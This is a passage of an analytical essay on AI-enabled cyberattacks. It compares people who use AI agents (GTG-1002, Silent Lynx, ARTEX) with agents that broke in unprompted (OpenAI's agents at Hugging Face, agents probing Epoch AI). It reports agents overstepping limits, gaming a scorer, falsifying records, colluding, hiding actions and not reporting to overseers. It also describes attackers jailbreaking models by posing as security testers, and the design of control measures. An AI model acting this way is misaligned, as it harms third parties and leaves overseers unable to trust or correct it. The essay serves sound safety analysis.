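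Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Staff gave no scientific help, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials to order. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These models did well on written biology tests, but the people who consulted them evidently didn't automatically gain that knowledge.

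The participants' experience suggests some reasons. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often got sequences and materials wrong, and beginners can't easily spot such errors. People with AI sent in their first orders sooner, but their orders were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy. Heavier users of AI were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users.

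The models may still have helped. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

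The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because so few people completed the main sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the results as a worst case for the most advanced systems, since models, tools and people's skill at using them all improve. A trained biologist, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, might gain a good deal more than a beginner.

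Zero Energy shows how different the result can be when the AI system does the work itself. GPT-6.2 Astra ran the commands, noticed when they failed and tried something else, so a user who knew nothing about networks would have been at little disadvantage. In the laboratory, someone who might not know what healthy cells look like had to carry out the AI's advice. A person with AI can therefore come close to matching an AI acting alone at stealing data, but Hong and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that the person's laboratory work can match the AI's theoretical knowledge.

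That doesn't give an AI acting without a malicious person an advantage in biology. Unless it controlled an automated laboratory, it would have to find people to carry out its instructions. Beginners would face the same difficulties as Hong and colleagues' participants, and experts might ask what the virus was for.

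## Attacks in which people used AI agents

Since 2025, several spies and thieves have bypassed the safeguards on AI agents and used the agents against real targets. In tests on practice networks, by contrast, researchers choose the target and can switch off the safeguards. A person wanted the harm in each of these real attacks, so the attacks are evidence about malicious people with AI.

### Ten minutes of supervision

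In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

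The operators gave Claude a target. Claude then mapped the network, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, tried stolen passwords on one system after another, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, it carried out several operations a second, far faster than anyone could type.

People still decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get into more systems, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours working through a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

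The bank thief who approved every theft gave up nearly all of his agents' speed. GTG-1002's operators lost much less speed because they approved whole stages of an attack. Even if an hour of Claude's work took ten minutes of an operator's attention, one operator could supervise about six intrusions at once. A person with AI can therefore control the main decisions and still work on a scale he couldn't reach by hand.

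The operators also had to check Claude's work because it often overstated what it had found, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle may be smaller now, given how reliably newer models got through AISI's hardest practice network.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The operators got round that by claiming to work for real security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. The same deception can fool people, but a human tester would probably have asked to speak to a client.

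The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic alone. The company names no victims, gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and publishes none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers in their own networks. It also sells the product it credits with the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", and recommends it for defence. But a company gains little from announcing that spies got its model to help commit a crime, so the basic story is probably true.

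The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is less certain, because Anthropic inferred it from the volume and pattern of requests. The share of work is also a poor measure of who was in charge. People may have spent only an afternoon choosing the 30 targets, but that choice determined who would be harmed.

The hacking methods were ordinary, and most of the tools were free programs that security testers already use. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 and cited it as an example of danger from scaffolding, the code around a model that lets it go from one stage of an attack to the next.

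### One railway employee's password

Silent Lynx is a hacking group that spies on governments in Central Asia. In November 2026 CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, reported finding one of the group's servers open to anyone on the internet. The server held stolen documents, hacking tools and the logs of an AI agent, with records from April to October, according to IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026).

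After getting into the network of Tajikistan's national railway, the group used one employee's login to enter the system Tajik ministries use to exchange official letters. An ordinary employee should not have been able to read other agencies' letters, but the system barely checked who could open which document. The operator took more than 2,000 documents sent to or through the Ministry of Defence, on matters such as flight clearances and air-defence cooperation.

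Satter reported in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say* (Reuters) that the attacker gave the work to Hermes, an open-source program for running AI agents. The agent began looking around in mid-August and got into the document system a couple of weeks later, where it wrote its own program to download and organise the files. CloudSEK told Reuters that Hermes planned and ran the attacks while the attacker only told it what to do, but did not give a percentage for the agent's share of the work.

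The operator left himself few decisions to make. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that he could send the agent orders from his phone and had set it up to run some destructive commands without asking him. The agent could have worked all night, but the operation seems to have run only during the day. According to IntelFusions, every recorded login and message to the agent fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. in Kazakhstan.

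This case is good evidence for the equivalence claim, because the same group had done much the same thing before. In 2023, under the name YoroTrooper, it stole data and passwords from officials in Tajikistan and three other countries, mostly through phishing emails, according to SC Media's *Central Asian governments subjected to YoroTrooper attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadowSilk Campaign Targets Central Asian Governments* reported that a related group reached at least 35 government victims between 2023 and July 2025 with phishing and ready-made hacking tools. Downloading 2,000 letters doesn't take AI, since a competent programmer could write the program in a day or so. Proper permission checks in the document system would have kept the operator out with or without his agent.

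The agent also had limits. In Uzbekistan, the group ran commands on a server belonging to the government's forestry system but never gained full control of it.

CloudSEK linked the group to Kazakhstan with medium confidence, and Antoniuk points out that this doesn't establish a connection to the Kazakh government. The evidence is mostly about one person, who wrote in Russian and worked hours that matched Kazakhstan's time zone. On 2 October he logged in from a home internet connection in Kazakhstan, four minutes before switching to a service that hid his location. In early October he had the agent wipe its logs, but it missed the folder that CloudSEK later found. IntelFusions, Satter and Antoniuk mention no arrest.

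### A tool that anyone could copy

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that turns a goal written in plain language into commands for a group of AI agents. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI said that attackers had used it since at least August, and that it let people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator privileges in under three hours, though a typical intrusion may take much longer.

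Different people directed these attacks. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that one attacker, apparently a Chinese criminal after money, got into a loan inquiry service at one South Korean bank and a mobile system for employees at another. According to the FBI, about 67,000 people had data stolen in the attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells cloud backups. The attack peaked at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

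The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* describes the same figure as sign-in attempts, and an FBI post quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) supports that reading. Attempts can far outnumber break-ins. In another campaign, a criminal group tried one exploit on more than 560,000 websites and got into 77, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Hacker Server Reveals WP-SHELLSTORM Backdooring Thousands of WordPress Sites* (2026).

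The security company CrowdStrike said that a Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, The Vanguard USA reported.

Some attackers also make their victims pay for the agents. Amazon set up decoy computers that recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers use to access paid AI models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to run agents that looked for more keys. IBTimes UK noted that Amazon couldn't verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere. Those reports should be treated with caution, since Claude has made up passwords.

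### Would more time have been enough?

A person without AI could have stolen the Tajik letters, and a skilled team could have done what GTG-1002 did with the same free tools. The 140 targets are harder for the equivalence claim. Someone working by hand can't always make up for being slow by taking longer, because victims repair weak points and change passwords. The number of intruders needed is roughly

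$$n = \frac{N t}{L}$$

where $N$ is the number of targets, $t$ is the time one intruder needs for each, and $L$ is how long the opportunity lasts. Suppose a skilled intruder needs a week for each target and most victims fix the weakness within four weeks. (These two figures are invented.) Working alone, he can break into four organisations before the opportunity closes. To reach 140 he needs 35 intruders, and any of them might talk.

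Ordinary software sometimes removes the need for helpers. The crew that got into only 77 sites with one exploit had others that worked better, and one research team counted about 25,000 sites that it broke into using automated scanners. But like the Slammer worm, such scanners work only on systems that share a known flaw. A loan service at one bank and an employee system at another are less likely to have the same flaw, and AI agents can adapt to each system.

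It is less clear how many accomplices the attackers did without. Reports of the attacks often refer to a single operator, but investigators can't easily tell how many people share a login. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, so many people may have known about the crime. A state's spies have colleagues who are paid to help and seldom report them. AI agents probably make more difference to an unskilled criminal, who would otherwise have to find and trust a skilled one.

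### Which defences still worked

Banning accounts worked against GTG-1002, as far as anyone outside the group knows, because Anthropic ran the model and could see what it was doing. Bans work less well against ARTEX, which can connect to models from many companies, so an attacker banned by one company can switch to another. If he is using a stolen key, the ban applies to the key's owner. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models because, according to the FBI, they are capable and cheap and have no observable guardrails when the user claims to be testing security.

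Attackers have repeatedly disguised their attacks as security tests. GTG-1002 claimed to be testing defences, and the Silent Lynx operator told his agent that it was a "red teamer" (someone who attacks a system to test it). ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) describes a criminal toolkit that probably used the same pretext. Real testers make such requests every day, so AI companies can't simply refuse them all and would have to check who is asking.

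ARTEX's developer withdrew the software on 8 October, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) counted 1,465 computers with ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could find. TechRadar reported that only 155 of them also ran a tool common in cyberattacks, so the full count doesn't measure criminal use.

Ordinary security measures still help. The FBI told organisations to list everything they have connected to the internet, limit what each account can do and restrict access to administrators' controls. A month earlier, it had issued similar advice with agencies from several other countries in *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). The hackers described in that report combined ordinary scanning software with manual work, and one of the flaws they exploited had been public since 2014. ZeroFox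 likewise concluded that AI makes sophisticated intrusions easier to attempt but "does not change defensive priorities".

AI does give defenders less time to act on those priorities. A patch contains clues about the flaw it repairs, and Google's researchers, whom The Blaze quotes, say that attackers now use AI to work out what a patch fixed and then attack organisations that haven't installed it. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that organisations may also struggle to get immediate help from their preferred specialists after a break-in if it happens during a surge of attacks.

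Investigators could still attribute some attacks because people make mistakes that agents can't hide, such as logging in from home. But even identified suspects are hard to prosecute when they live in another country, especially if its government employs them, and this was already true before hackers used agents.

### How the cases came to light

GTG-1002 used a model whose owner was monitoring its use. In most of the other cases, the attackers left their own files exposed. CrowdStrike learned about the South Korean bank attacks partly from folders the attacker had left exposed. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Paganini, 2026) describes another spying operation that researchers found the same way. Cybernews' *Careless hacker leaves gift card fraud blueprint open* describes a fraud that apparently used Claude.

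| Attack | How investigators found it | Known timing |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model | Detected in mid-September 2025 |
| Tajik documents | Open server | Records from April to October 2026 |
| South Korean banks | Partly through open folders | Folders open by mid-August 2026, findings published in October |
| Thai finance ministry | Open folders | Folders open between 9 and 13 July 2026, with the operation apparently still under way |
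| Gift card fraud | Open server | Running since at least March 2026, found in late July |

Careful attackers are probably missing from this list. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attackers are careless and 500 are careful, and investigators find 20 per cent of the careless ones and 1 per cent of the careful ones. They would find 100 careless attackers and 5 careful ones, and might conclude that 95 per cent of people who use AI agents for crime are careless.

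The open folders also let investigators learn what the agents had done, because they contained the attackers' instructions and the agents' logs. A victim who sees only the break-in may not be able to tell an agent from a person with ordinary software, so some attacks recorded as human work may have involved agents. The logs are biased, since agents tend to exaggerate their successes. Still, they are a weakness for attackers who use agents, because a thief working by hand may need more accomplices but doesn't have to write down his orders.

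Companies that sell AI or security produced most of this evidence, and they gain when customers worry about AI attacks. The FBI has no product to sell, but its alert relied on the same companies for two figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The three-hour figure came from Microsoft, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, and The Vanguard USA traces the FBI's count of ARTEX control panels to Censys, the security company that published Lake's count.

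## Intrusions by AI agents that no person intended

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents chose the target themselves, whereas the spies and thieves who used AI agents had picked their own victims. OpenAI didn't realise this until a week after the attack had ended. Nobody at OpenAI wanted anything from Hugging Face, so the incident is a large, real version of the analyst's case. It left better evidence than most break-ins because the agents wrote down what they were doing and why.

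### A test with impossible tasks

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack, so that it can design suitable safeguards. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. According to the instructions, any other method would count as a failure.

Some of the tasks were made unsolvable by mistake, because the flaw doesn't give anyone access to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of them.

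From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, each meant to work alone. It later invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to find out what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could exchange messages through a service that supplied them all with software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

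Agents with solvable tasks seem mostly to have just worked on them. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so on average an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

The agents soon divided the work among themselves. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others delegated parts of their work. They agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing a job. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

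### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one and would have accepted the flags.

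The attack grew out of that effort. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold private records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day they got into the company's servers. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI, they went from running commands in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

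Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one reason. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as seeking to help the other agents. When it had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

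OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Hugging Face's investigators did too, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The difference matters for designing tests, but on either account the agents' goal was to pass, and harming Hugging Face was not part of that goal.

### The agent that declined

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in.

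Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, but Wijk and colleagues describe a few exceptions. One agent worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and refused to take any part in it. A second kept using stolen login details but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

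An agent's refusal made little difference when hundreds of others could do the same work. Telling a person could have ended the attack, but no agent did so. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had nobody to report to.

It is hard to imagine 700 people keeping such a secret. If each of them independently had only a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that they would all stay quiet is

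$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.0009$$

or less than one in a thousand. People who had joined a conspiracy would be more loyal than that, and they would influence one another. Even so, this is the best real evidence that replacing human accomplices with AI agents removes a check. Part of the problem may be easy to fix, since developers could give agents a way to report what they see and train them to use it.

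The agents were also unusually willing to help each other. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Human thieves, by contrast, usually expect a share of the money and can fall out over it.

OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. It had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool, and the habit of working together seems to have carried over to situations without the tool. Training had also rewarded some rule-breaking. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website didn't let it set one. The agent gave itself administrator powers, changed the time and earned the reward. The reward strengthened whatever had worked, as it did with the agent that ran to the coin's old spot.

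### How far to trust the investigation

The break-in clearly happened. Hugging Face independently reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, and OpenAI had nothing to gain by falsely confessing to the attack.

The agents' motives are less certain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They had no access to the other model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

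Agents had also altered entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though all the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. They estimate that their records cover a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse. Wijk and colleagues say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

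### Nine days, after two months of signs

The first break-in at Hugging Face happened on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The agents had needed less than a day to reach nearly all their targets. This speed seems to fit Wiener's argument that a fast machine can finish before its owner understands what it is doing, although people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the attack began.

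| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled security incidents still didn't grasp the importance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents running ExploitGym | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
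| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the service that supplied their software | OpenAI took it offline, fixed it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found the intruders | It locked them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and stopped the test |
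| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, which was plenty of time to stop a test. Speed helps explain why OpenAI didn't interrupt the attack, but not why the attack could start.

Hugging Face's lockout worked, but the attack had mostly subsided by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but don't know which one.

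OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and, although they tried to falsify records of their actions, made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. Still, companies tend to be optimistic about how their new safeguards would have handled an old failure. Police have no comparable way to read a human burglar's reasoning. A developer could also monitor a criminal's agents this way, as long as the criminal runs them on the developer's computers.

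### What a malicious intruder would have done differently

From Hugging Face's side, the agents behaved much as criminals do. They used other people's logins, moved from machine to machine and copied private data. They also disguised some of their actions. For example, one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

However, the agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks and fooling the scorer, and only rarely about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues warn that their searches could have missed better-hidden examples. An employee who believes a false label is still misled, even if the agent meant it to fool only software.

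The agents differed most clearly from human attackers in what they did with their access. A thief with the same access could have sold private code and working passwords. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face said that the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The agent that had handed out so many assignments stopped focusing on Hugging Face's servers once they seemed to have no connection to the test.

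The agents had no wish to do harm, but this limited the damage only because more damage wouldn't have helped them pass. It also didn't make them careful. A few days later, agents in OpenAI's own network made changes that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A thief could have got in that way, just as anyone with the link could open the analyst's folder of bank details.

OpenAI also helped Hugging Face investigate once it knew about the intrusion, which a criminal would not do. It told Hugging Face what it had found, compared evidence with the company, and had stopped running the prototype by 25 July.

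In the GTG-1002 attacks, Claude did most of the work, but people chose the 30 targets. At OpenAI, the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target because they guessed that it might have something useful, so nobody could have predicted the attack by asking who had a grudge against Hugging Face or a use for its data.

A criminal with the same agents could be at least as dangerous. OpenAI expects criminals to build and refine such groups of agents. Hugging Face would then face the same methods from agents that kept going until they had something worth selling. It would respond in much the same way, by cancelling passwords and rebuilding machines. But police could look for the criminal, whereas OpenAI had to repair its tests and training.

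### Other intrusions in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the largest known case of its kind. In September, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reported five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had escaped from a test and reached a real organisation's systems. The companies disclosed all five themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says that incidents at all three companies reportedly involved the same outside testing firm. This suggests a shared fault in how people set up the tests, but it doesn't explain what the agents did with the opportunity.

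Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate for those tests could easily be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. We can't assume the same rate for ordinary errands such as asking about spare parts, because these tests may push agents much harder. In one of the tests, the last safeguard against an agent's malicious code was the maintainer who refused it.

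The problem extends beyond one unusual prototype. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public.

In October, Trajectory Labs ran an experiment to see what AI agents do when a task can't be done. According to the Russian site AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the company asked the agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the real problems. They looked for administrators' passwords and confidential records, and some posed as Epoch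 staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this independently.

Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to message its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours. They also tried more than 200 times to open the records of how Epoch grades answers, so the hotline was not enough to stop them. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

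Nobody told these agents to break in, but the instruction never to give up is close to the analyst's "get the figures however you can". Trajectory Labs also knew that the task was impossible, so it bears more responsibility than an analyst who never imagined a break-in. Still, it did not want Epoch's passwords, just as the analyst did not want the bank details.

Most of these agents were taking tests, many of which involved hacking. But OpenAI's records suggest that being told to hack something doesn't fully explain the intrusions, because some agents were doing office tasks like the analyst's. In May, an agent in training tried to break through restrictions to get online documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government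 website was researching healthcare spending.

The number of cases is unknown. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators it lost control of agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that every major AI developer faces such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one company. If both sides are right, the public record leaves out most of the incidents at OpenAI and perhaps many at other developers.

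### A warning or bad testing?

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and described it in its technical report as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The findings of Ajeya Cotra and her fellow investigators give good reason to take the warning seriously. The investigators treat the attack as a case of misalignment, and show that the agents understood they were breaking the rules, recruited one another and together achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone.

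Others see the breach mainly as a human failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. On this reading, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of persistent agents a hacking test with impossible tasks, ran it in an environment that agents had already compromised once, and left it running after an alert. That would make the breach a strong example for Higgins, who thinks talk of rogue agents lets companies avoid blame.

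OpenAI had also relaxed its safeguards. The agents ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because the test was supposed to measure everything the models could do. They also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial programming agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that adding those instructions and the software that surrounds the commercial product could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. If that reduction had applied to each agent separately, fewer than 7 would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, and there might have been too few to organise. But no outsider has confirmed these results, and a single agent can be enough to carry out a break-in.

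There is strong evidence of negligence, which explains how the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they tried. Ordinary software given an impossible task reports an error or crashes, and a careless company can leave it running for weeks without the software attacking anyone. Knight Capital's program did enormous damage, but not by working around its instructions. A full explanation of the July attack has to include both the careless testing and the agents' tendency to break rules when they got stuck.

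OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but the combination may not be so rare. In October, Trajectory Labs produced similar behaviour, apparently in another company's model, with an impossible task and an instruction to persist. People also often give agents impossible tasks unknowingly, such as when a file has moved or a website is down.

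OpenAI has since become much faster at noticing such incidents. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, an agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with nine days in July, but the training run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. The incident suggests that stronger barriers had not stopped OpenAI's agents from looking for a way past them.

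## How developers, experts and the law separate the two

OpenAI couldn't solve its problem with runaway agents by closing an account or waiting for the police to arrest someone. Developers, risk experts and lawmakers have to decide whether to treat such agents differently from criminals. A developer that separates the two has to write and pay for two plans, so its choice is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. The evidence is limited because people also put things in separate categories out of habit.

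### Two plans at Google DeepMind

In Google DeepMind's safety paper, Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences they require. They separate misuse, where the user has bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI system does, because they think stopping bad people takes very different measures from stopping bad AI systems.

The plan against misuse is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. The developer first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and adds special protection only if it could. This means training the model to refuse harmful requests, offering the risky abilities only to approved users and guarding the model's files against theft. Developers can also use AI to repair weak points in critical infrastructure before criminals exploit them.

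The plan against misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train a system that doesn't pursue unwanted aims. This requires people to judge the system's work accurately, which gets harder as its abilities outgrow theirs, so Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help. The second, in case the training fails, is AI control, in which the developer treats the system as a company might treat an employee who could be a spy.

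| Type of measure | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests | Judge its behaviour well enough to train out unwanted aims |
| Access | Give risky abilities only to approved users | Limit what the system itself can reach |
| Monitoring | Look for people seeking dangerous help | Look for harmful actions by the system |
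| Testing | Have a team try to misuse the model | Check that the safeguards hold if the system is misaligned |

The two columns differ more than the row names suggest. Requiring approval for users would not have prevented the July attack, because the user was OpenAI. Cutting off the agents' internet access would have prevented it, and would also have stopped a thief running the same agents on the same computers.

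Monitoring overlaps more, as Ngo argues, since the same software can check both what a user asks for and what an agent does. But Shah and colleagues warn developers to be careful about training a system on what the monitor finds, because the system may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Criminals also learn from seeing who gets banned, though the developer isn't training them.

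Safeguards are easier to test against malicious people than against future AI systems. A developer can hire a team to play the criminals and give it advantages that real criminals lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The team is a fair stand-in because its members are human too. Nobody has an equally good stand-in for a future AI system more capable than its testers.

Shah and colleagues suggest making the system more capable as one remedy for mistakes, where the system doesn't know it is doing harm. That might have helped if the analyst's agent had mistaken the pump company's database for a public one. But if the agent knew it wasn't allowed in and went in anyway, greater capability would only make it better at breaking in. A developer who misclassifies an incident could therefore make the next one worse.

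The company's researchers don't claim that the groups cover every case or that each case belongs to only one. For a mixed case, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal, they would combine measures from both plans. They also call their approach exploratory. It describes what they expected to need in April 2025, not what has worked since.

### Where the lists put a break-in

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malicious use from other risks, which it divides into malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It classes cyberattacks as malicious use. It groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability under malfunctions, whereas Google DeepMind separates misaligned systems from mistaken ones.

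The attack on Hugging Face, which happened five months after the report came out, was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so it would belong in two of these chapters. Bengio and colleagues group the risks by cause, but they group the ways of managing them by type of measure, such as technical safeguards and social resilience. This makes sense if many of the measures help against more than one group of risks.

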